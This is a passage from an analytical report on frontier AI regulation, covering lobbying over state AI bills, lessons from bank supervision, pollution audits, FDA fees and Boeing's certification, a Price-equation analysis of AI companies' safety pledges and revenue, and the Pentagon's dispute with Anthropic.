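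The reply is weaker for a company just above the limit. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. A 1% cost is unlikely to stop a serious competitor, but it might encourage a smaller company to sell itself to a larger one.

Von Thun's accusation fits the trade measures better than the safety rules. Amodei wants to block shipments of advanced chips to China, stop Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. These measures would hold back the cheapest substitutes for Anthropic's products, and Stigler listed restrictions on substitutes among the favours that industries seek. Amodei also has a security argument for the measures, and the fact that he owns shares doesn't weaken it. Lawmakers can judge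 the safety rules and the trade measures separately, since they could impose a waiting period on American developers without banning chip shipments to Chinese ones.

### Lobbying, party politics or drafting?

A change to a bill can be traced to lobbying most confidently when a company made a specific, dated request and lawmakers then did what it asked. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 are the best example. In July, Anthropic had asked lawmakers to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the attorney general from seeking penalties before a model caused harm. The legislature removed the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amendments weakened the bill, but they also moved Anthropic from conditional opposition to cautious support.

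The reason for the veto is less clear. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but so did prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, and Elon Musk supported it. Newsom may have been swayed by the companies, his party, or his own worry about losing an industry. After the veto he asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 follows much of their report, which emphasised transparency. The shift from banning releases to requiring disclosure therefore came partly from deliberate drafting as well as from pressure.

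Legislative drafting explains more of the RAISE Act's final form, since much of the new text comes from California's law. But it doesn't explain why New York gave up its ban on release and its larger fines. Hochul could have asked for California's definitions and kept the ban and the fines, just as New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Technology companies opposed the original bill, and she signed the compromise about a week after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws. Either the companies' opposition or the threat of a federal challenge would have favoured a text that another large state had already adopted.

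In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law on AI discrimination with one that relies mostly on notices to consumers. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, but no court had ruled. Colorado faced company and federal pressure at once, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the 2024 law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have strengthened an existing wish to change it.

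Utah is a clear case of political pressure. Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, a law on safety plans and incident reports, which passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah has no frontier developer that the bill could have driven away. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so supporting the bill did not ruin his standing with his party's voters. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he plans to reintroduce the bill.

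Lobbying failed to stop Connecticut's broad AI law, SB 5. The trade group CCIA opposed it at a hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto, but he signed it. Elections best explain why the FRONTIER Act changed from a ceiling to a floor. The technology industry had lobbied for a ceiling throughout, and Trahan changed the clause 16 days after her party won both chambers.

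## What happened in other industries when firms could choose their overseers?

Frontier developers choose most of the outsiders who examine their models, and sometimes pay them. The AI industry is too small and too young to show whether this makes the examiners lenient. There is more evidence from banking, where supervisors have rated thousands of firms for decades, and from pollution control, where economists have run a randomised trial with auditors. The histories of drug and aircraft regulation are less conclusive, but they involve two arrangements that AI may come to rely on. Drug companies pay fees to their regulator, and aircraft manufacturers do part of their regulator's work.

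### The same bank under two examiners

An American bank can get its charter, or licence to operate, from a state or from the federal government. Comparing state and federal supervisors would be misleading, since banks may pick the one they expect to suit them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rotation that followed a 1994 law. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered bank, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition.

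Each inspection ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). A bad rating can make deposit insurance more expensive and count against a bank that wants to merge or open branches. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. On average, federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse than state examiners did. This gap is small on a five-point scale, but ratings seldom change, and it is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest for the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

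Banks also held slightly more capital under federal examiners and reported lower profits and more bad loans, though reported bad loans rose by only 0.04 percentage points on an average of about 1.2%. Their lending did not grow more slowly. Some banks began adjusting their accounts two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so the rating gap probably understates the difference in strictness.

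It is harder to show that leniency did damage. Banks were more likely to get into severe trouble later if federal examiners had rated them much more harshly than state examiners had. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap (a typical difference between banks) was associated with a 40% higher chance of severe trouble. But the size of the gap was not random, so it could partly reflect something else about those banks.

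Agarwal and colleagues also tested why state examiners were softer. The gap grew by about half when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that state officials were protecting local jobs and lending. It was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners. Measures of state corruption did not explain the gap, and neither did the prospect of a job in finance. States whose examiners most often moved to financial firms were, if anything, stricter. The researchers took those moves as a sign of able examiners.

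This makes the movement of staff between AI agencies and developers look less worrying than the agencies' small budgets and their governments' hopes for growth. But the evidence on careers comes from online CVs and mostly concerns small banks. Bank examiners can find work at many banks, while people who test frontier models have only a few possible employers in the industry, so they have more reason not to offend any of them.

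AI has no common rating that would reveal a lenient examiner. To detect leniency, two bodies would have to test the same model by the same method and publish separate verdicts. The order of testing might matter too. The slides for *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), which use the same bank rotation, argue that banks identified as troubled early in the 2008 crisis were likely to receive more scrutiny throughout it.

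### Banks that switch supervisors

The rotation shows how examiners differ when banks cannot choose them. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) studies banks that changed supervisors by moving between state and national charters. Supervisors have a financial reason to want these banks. Fees from national banks fund almost all of the budget of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises them, and most state banking departments also charge fees.

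Among banks that kept a national charter, 11.8% of inspections ended in a rating of 3 or worse, compared with 6.3% for banks that had moved to a state charter in the past year. Banks that moved from a state to a national charter also did better than those that kept a state charter, with 3.1% against 13.0%. A difference in leniency between the supervisors could explain better ratings for switches in one direction but not in both, so supervisors may have favoured newcomers. But supervisors are supposed to turn away weak applicants, so the banks that switched may have been safer to begin with.

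Rezende tried to separate these explanations by using differences in fees, which can push a bank to switch for reasons unrelated to its safety. He estimated that switching reduced the chance of a bad rating to almost zero. This estimate is fragile because it rests on only 288 inspections of banks that had switched to a state charter and 98 of banks that had switched to a national one, and because Rezende attributes most of its difference from his simpler estimates to the model's mathematical form.

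Failure rates are better evidence. If the banks that switched regulators were safer, they should have failed less often than other banks with the same rating. Among banks with the top rating at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years failed about three times as often by 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, those that had switched failed about 50% more often. Rezende cautions that switching may not have caused the failures, as does Rosen (2005), using earlier data. But the ratings would still be misleading if switching only made weak banks look sounder than they were.

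Colonial Bank moved from a national to a state charter in 2008, while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and failed in 2009. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricts such moves by troubled banks, as the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains. Banks can also have innocent reasons to move. A law professor told the Richmond Fed that small banks like state supervisors because those supervisors are more likely to answer the phone.

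AI developers cannot switch public regulators so easily, because the EU's and New York's rules apply wherever a developer has its headquarters. They have more choice over voluntary testing, as when Anthropic left the British institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1. A rule equivalent to the Dodd-Frank restriction would bar a developer from replacing an evaluator while a serious finding remains unresolved.

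### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An auditor could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

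Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes, which have only partial counterparts in AI:

| | Old system | New system | Nearest AI arrangement |
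|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random | Developers choose their evaluators |
| **Payment** | The plant paid, at a price it negotiated | A central pool paid a flat fee that covered the work | OpenAI pays assessors whatever they find; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| **Checks on the auditor** | Very few | Another team repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | Two bodies sometimes test the same model, but not as a check on each other |
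| **Reward for accuracy** | None | Higher pay for accurate reports, from the second year | None |

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The result held within audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so it did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

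About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions in the reformed group had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because honest audits exposed them to the regulator's harshest penalties, which it saved for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself, but that comparison was not randomised. The trial therefore does not show that paying AI evaluators from a central fund would be enough. In the game with good and poor auditors, problems arose when a government could not tell them apart, and Gujarat's regulator had repeat readings to help it do that.

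AI models are easier to check than factories in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team can run the same tests on an identical copy of a model. Violations are less clearly defined for AI, because developers set most of their own thresholds and sometimes revise them, whereas Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant. AI audits also have fewer penalties behind them, and more honest reports might not change what developers do unless a regulator acts on the results.

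### Drug reviews that companies pay for

By the early 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to approve an ordinary new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to decide on most applications by set deadlines. The fee for a major application is now more than $4 million, and fees provide about two thirds of the budget for regulating human drugs. Congress must renew the system every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry before each renewal.

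The reviews did become faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The FDA used the fees to hire reviewers, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the number of staff affected review speed more than the source of their pay did. If so, Congress could have achieved much the same speed by paying for the reviewers with taxpayers' money.

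The evidence on safety is mixed. The same government report found that 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after it. That difference is too small to mean much, and it varied with the years compared. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. Few drugs are withdrawn, so this estimate was very uncertain (a 95% interval of 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed some of the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to later safety problems.

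Even if the deadlines did some harm, the law may have been worthwhile. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 lost through drugs that were later withdrawn. The gains are economic benefits converted into years of life, not counts of patients saved. The comparison suits drugs better than frontier AI. A company can withdraw a drug, and most of the people at risk are those who take it, but nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied its weights.

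The FDA's fees are a fairly safe way for firms to pay their own regulator. A drug company cannot take its fee to another American regulator, and it pays for a decision, whether or not the drug is approved. The industry's influence comes through the negotiations held every five years. Something similar for AI, such as the industry-funded testing body that Demis Hassabis proposed, could ease the shortage of money at public agencies. Five fees of $4 million would triple the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the FDA collects from a large industry in which no single company pays most of the total. Two or three AI developers might supply most of an AI regulator's fees, and any of them could then cause a budget crisis by delaying its next model.

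### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's eyes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on engineers employed by manufacturers to check on its behalf that aircraft designs meet its rules, because it lacks the staff to check everything. It used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed its own under a system called Organization Designation Authorization.

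Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had begun selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing aircraft. Boeing wanted airlines to move pilots to the new plane without costly simulator training, and promised Southwest $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed the training. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know this, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS before the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

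By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US transport department's inspector general. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that an FAA office of 45 people was overseeing about 1,500 people at Boeing. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a congressional committee later published, 39% of the engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

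Delegation made the failure easier, but it was probably not the only cause. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have deceived a better-staffed agency too. U.S. airlines had also gone almost a decade with very few passenger deaths while the FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers. Boeing's schedule and sales promises put pressure on the people doing the FAA's checks, which shows how competition can affect a regulator that has no competitors and does not depend on the company's fees. One disaster is not enough to tell how often delegation fails.

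Oversight of frontier AI depends even more on the companies' expertise than aviation oversight does. Developers run most of the tests on their own models, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on OpenAI's answers. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, and it grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, though China had done so two days earlier. The American AI agency has no such power, and a foreign agency can act early, as China did, only if it has access to the model.

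In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each engineer at a manufacturer who acts on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. The FAA had already taken over the final inspection of each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume these inspections in alternate weeks, while the FAA does them in the others. An AI agency with few staff could similarly test some models itself and compare its results with the developers'. It should not announce which models it will test, since some banks that alternated between two examiners tidied their accounts before the stricter one's turn.

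## Did the market select the companies, or did they change themselves?

Auditors, regulators and legislators try to change how firms behave. An industry can also become more or less careful without any firm changing, if customers move between more and less careful firms. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and overtook OpenAI in revenue, so both kinds of change happened together. The American geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates their effects.

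### The Price equation

The sum that split the hypothetical industry's lost pledges into selection and policy changes is the share form of Price's equation. If z is a company's score for some trait, and s and s′ are its shares of the industry's revenue at the start and the end, the change in the revenue-weighted average score is

Δz̄ = Σ(s′ − s)z + Σs′Δz

The first sum is the selection term. The second is the revision term, which here covers copied and imposed changes as well as chosen ones.

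Biologists usually write the equation differently. Let w be a company's growth factor, so that w = 3 if its revenue tripled, and let w̄ be the growth factor of the whole industry. Then

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where the covariance and the average both weight companies by their starting shares. Since a company's new share is s′ = sw/w̄, dividing this version by w̄ gives the share form. The covariance is positive when companies with higher scores grow faster than the rest. Both versions are algebraic identities, true of any set of figures.

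### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In this simplified example, a company scores 1 if it has a public pause commitment and 0 if it doesn't. The scoring is not a published measure. Anthropic scores 1 at the end of 2025 and 0 in mid-2026, and OpenAI scores 0 on both dates.

The revenue figures are run rates, meaning revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Altman expected OpenAI to end 2025 at $20 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, and Anthropic ended it at about $9 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gives an investor estimate of about $40 billion for OpenAI in August 2026, and $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue therefore rose from 31% ($9 billion of $29 billion) to 62% ($65 billion of $105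 billion).

- Selection: (0.62 − 0.31) × 1 + (0.38 − 0.69) × 0 = +0.31
- Revision: 0.62 × (0 − 1) + 0.38 × 0 = −0.62
- Total: −0.31

The share of revenue under a pause commitment fell to zero because Anthropic changed its policy. If Anthropic had kept its pledge and grown just as fast, that share would have doubled. The popular story, in which customers leave the careful company until its rule disappears, would be right only if the selection term were negative.

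The run rates are poor data, though. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales. Investors got the $40 billion by trying to put OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's basis. When OpenAI told them that its revenue had grown by 70%, they applied that growth to their estimate and got about $70 billion. The real figure on OpenAI's own basis was $50 billion, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. With 70% growth, that implies about $29 billion for the earlier date.

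The prospectus has better figures, but only for Anthropic. Annual accounts in a prospectus must be audited, while quarterly ones usually are not. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The 2025 total is about half the run rate Anthropic quoted at the end of that year, which can happen without deception when revenue grows almost twelvefold in a year.

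Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The growth rate in the German financial site Finanzen's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) implies that this was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the same year, which implies that it started at about $3.4 billion. The table repeats the calculation with these year-on-year figures and with some of the doubtful assumptions changed.

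| Figures | Anthropic's share | Selection | Revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run rates, end of 2025 to mid-2026** | 0.31 to 0.62 | +0.31 | −0.62 | −0.31 |
| **The same, with OpenAI at $29 billion in mid-2026** | 0.31 to 0.69 | +0.38 | −0.69 | −0.31 |
| **Quarterly revenue, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026** | 0.29 to 0.63 | +0.34 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| **The same, if a fifth of Anthropic's revenue were really its cloud partners' cut** | 0.25 to 0.58 | +0.33 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

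The total always equals minus Anthropic's starting share, because neither company has the pledge at the end. The selection term stays positive despite the accounting difference if the partners' cut is the same fraction in both years, because removing the cut lowers Anthropic's revenue but not its growth factor.

### What the positive term does not show

The timing is a bigger problem than the accounting. Anthropic's revenue was roughly $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. About 72% of that increase came in the second quarter, after Anthropic had dropped the pledge on 24 February, but the sum above counts all of it as growth by a company with the pledge.

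The remedy is to split the period at the date of the change. Nobody has published the shares for that day, but if Anthropic's had reached 0.40, selection would contribute +0.09 and revision −0.40. Later changes in share contribute nothing because both companies score 0.

Older figures avoid this problem. OpenAI's share of business use of AI models fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in late 2025, while Anthropic reached 32%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Anthropic had its pledge to pause from September 2023 onwards, so customers moved towards it for more than two years while the pledge was in place.

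The scoring is also open to dispute. Anthropic's pledge had a competitor clause from October 2024, so perhaps it should score only 0.5, which would halve every figure in the table. OpenAI arguably deserves more than 0, because it signed the 2024 Seoul agreement, in which it promised not to develop a model whose extreme risks it could not contain. With Anthropic at 1, the selection term for the run rates falls to +0.15 if OpenAI scores 0.5 throughout, and to zero if OpenAI scores 1. The term becomes negative only if OpenAI's commitment was stronger than Anthropic's, which would be hard to defend.

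With only two companies, the selection term is the same for any trait that Anthropic had and OpenAI lacked. For example, Anthropic names many of its models after kinds of writing, such as Sonnet and Opus, and scoring that trait as 1 also gives a selection term of +0.31. Anthropic's coding tool is a more likely cause of its growth. The Wall Street Journal partly attributed the company's lead to the tool, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). As far as is known, Anthropic also never paused training under its pledge, so customers never had to wait for a model because of it. Anthropic grew very fast while it had the pledge, but the figures don't show that it could have done so if it had paused training.

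The growth gap had closed by the autumn. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's nearly 50%, so Anthropic's share stayed at about 63%. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery to new models, steep price cuts and more useful agents. A new model can apparently change which company grows faster within a few months, which leaves little time for a difference in safety rules to have a visible effect.

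### Selection inside a company

A change that counts as revision for a company may come from selection among its teams. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 work on safety, and a year later it has 2,000, of whom 300 do. Nobody has changed jobs or opinions, but the safety staff have fallen from 20% to 15% of the company. An outsider comparing companies would record that this one became less careful, although the change happened because its other teams grew faster.

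Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the Price equation to several levels at once. If g stands for a group, such as a company or a department, and i for a member of it, the basic version is

w̄Δπ̄ = Cov_g(w^g, π^g) + E_g[Cov_i(w_i^g, π_i^g)]

Here π is performance and w is fitness, roughly how much a group or member expands its influence. The first covariance is positive if better-performing groups expand faster than other groups, and the second is positive if better-performing members gain influence within their own group. Harré splits the within-group part into separate terms for people and AI agents, and adds terms for how the influence of each kind varies with the performance of the other. A company that gives more and more work to its best AI agents would have a positive AI term.

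Unlike the share form above, Harré's basic version has no term for members who change their own behaviour. Applying Price's equation at both levels gives this as a third term, E_g[E_i(w_i^g Δπ_i^g)]. In Anthropic's case, the change belongs in Harré's second covariance if people who favoured the pledge lost influence to people who didn't, and in the missing term if the same people changed their minds.

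Harré also models competition between sets of rules. The proportion of organisations that use rule set j, written r_j, changes at the rate

ṙ_j = r_j(V_j − V̄)

where V_j is the benefit of the rules minus the cost of monitoring, enforcing and updating them, and V̄ is the average across all the rule sets. A strict rule can therefore spread if it makes people and AI systems work together well enough to cover its cost. But a rule spreads in this model only by outperforming others, so it has no place for a government that makes everyone adopt the same one.

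Outsiders can estimate the term between companies, as in the sums above, if they agree on the scores. Estimating the terms within companies requires data on each team's staff, budget and computing power over time, which developers rarely publish. AI agents may be easier to measure than people, since a company can log which agents it runs and what they do. An appendix to Harré's paper discusses measures of fitness and performance, but the paper's case studies describe institutions without estimating the terms.

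In one of those cases, whether selection took place depends on which units we consider. Amazon abandoned scheduling software that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, after absences and protests. Harré calls this negative selection against a set of rules, which is fair if the units are the software systems that Amazon might use. If the units are companies, this was not selection, because Amazon survived and changed its own practice.

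### Companies that came and went

In its simplest form, market selection eliminates companies, but few frontier developers have disappeared since 2022. Inflection, which had signed the same White House commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic, lost two founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. Amazon hired the founders of Adept that June, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI in August. In each case the larger company licensed the start-up's technology and left a smaller business behind. The usual explanation is training costs, and nobody has shown that a strict safety rule caused any of the three to decline.

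New companies also entered the market. Musk's xAI and DeepSeek both started in 2023 without a published safety framework. The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and two others started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, promising to release no product before a safe superintelligence. Investors gave it $1 billion within three months, so at least some investors will fund a company that makes a much stricter promise than Anthropic's. But it had no product to sell, so it doesn't affect an average weighted by revenue.

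Price's equation needs an extra term for new companies, because they have no old score to compare with. If entrants take a share e of the industry and their average score is z_e, then

Δz̄ = (1 − e) × (change among the existing companies) + e × (z_e − z̄)

where z̄ is the old average. Suppose half of an industry's revenue is under a pledge, and a newcomer without one takes 10% of the market equally from everyone. The average falls by 0.05, though no existing company has changed its rules or lost ground to another existing company.

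Mergers also make it harder to tell whether the market selected the companies. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, sells computing power to Anthropic, so when Anthropic takes customers from Grok, some of the money may return to Grok's owner. Google is in a similar position because it is both a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it. A company is unlikely to disappear when it earns money from its rivals' success.

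Investors can also postpone the process Alchian described, in which loss-making firms disappear. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue of $10 billion. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was much smaller, at $567 million. While investors are willing to fund losses like OpenAI's, a developer's survival depends on what they expect of it in several years, and a safety rule that looks costly today might not matter to them.

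### Staff who left

A company's safety staff can leave even if its published policies stay the same. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI broke up the team. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance staff, told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

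OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. Even if it had hired nobody since, the fall Kokotajlo described would have taken the people working on AGI safety from roughly 4% of the staff to 2%. His figures are one critic's estimate, and they depend on who counts as working on AGI safety. A researcher who makes a chatbot more reliable, for example, might or might not count. The figures also leave out new hires in other safety roles. Comparable counts for other developers are not public.

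In the Price equation, a resignation counts as a change within a company, even if the person who leaves never changes their mind. If that person joins a rival, the rival changes too. Leike's move lowered one company's score and raised another's without changing the total number of safety researchers. Such moves could widen the differences between developers, as careful staff gather at one company and the others lose the people most likely to object.

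Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using their governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean oversight that still exists on paper but no longer affects decisions, for example because reviewers have less time or cannot raise objections with anyone senior. If this happens, a company can keep a score of 1 for a published rule that no longer constrains it, and a calculation based on policies will not reflect the change.

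Frimpong attributes much of this loss to competition, but the study is weak evidence for that. All four companies were under heavy competitive pressure and had already been through public controversies, so there was no calmer company to compare them with. Public documents also contain little information about how often managers overruled their reviewers, which is the subject of the theory.

### The Pentagon as a customer

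A government can also select companies by choosing which ones it buys from. The US Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July. In September it insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department's pressure therefore changed most of Anthropic's policy before the two sides fell out over the last two restrictions.

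On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department removed Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the customer, so selection in that market worked against a safety rule. If Anthropic had held 40% of the department's spending on such models and been the only company with the restrictions, the selection term for that market would be −0.40 and the revision term would be zero.

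Two courts disagreed about what the department was punishing. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. She found that the department wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one.

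Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon thought the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

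If Lin is right about the motive, the department selected against companies that criticize it publicly, and a quieter company with the same two restrictions might have kept its contract. On the majority's reading of the law, any supplier whose product refuses certain tasks is at risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

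Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

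There is no sign that other customers left Anthropic. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the number of customers that paid it at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later, and these customers included more than half of the Fortune 500. These totals don't isolate the effect of the dispute, because growth that fast would hide the loss of several hundred defence contractors, or the gain of as many customers who admired Anthropic's refusal.

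When Anthropic signed the $200 million contract, it was worth about 17% of the company's revenue for the previous six months. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $200 million in a little over a day. The department's threat to leave would have been far more serious a year earlier, and would still be serious for a developer that depends on military work.
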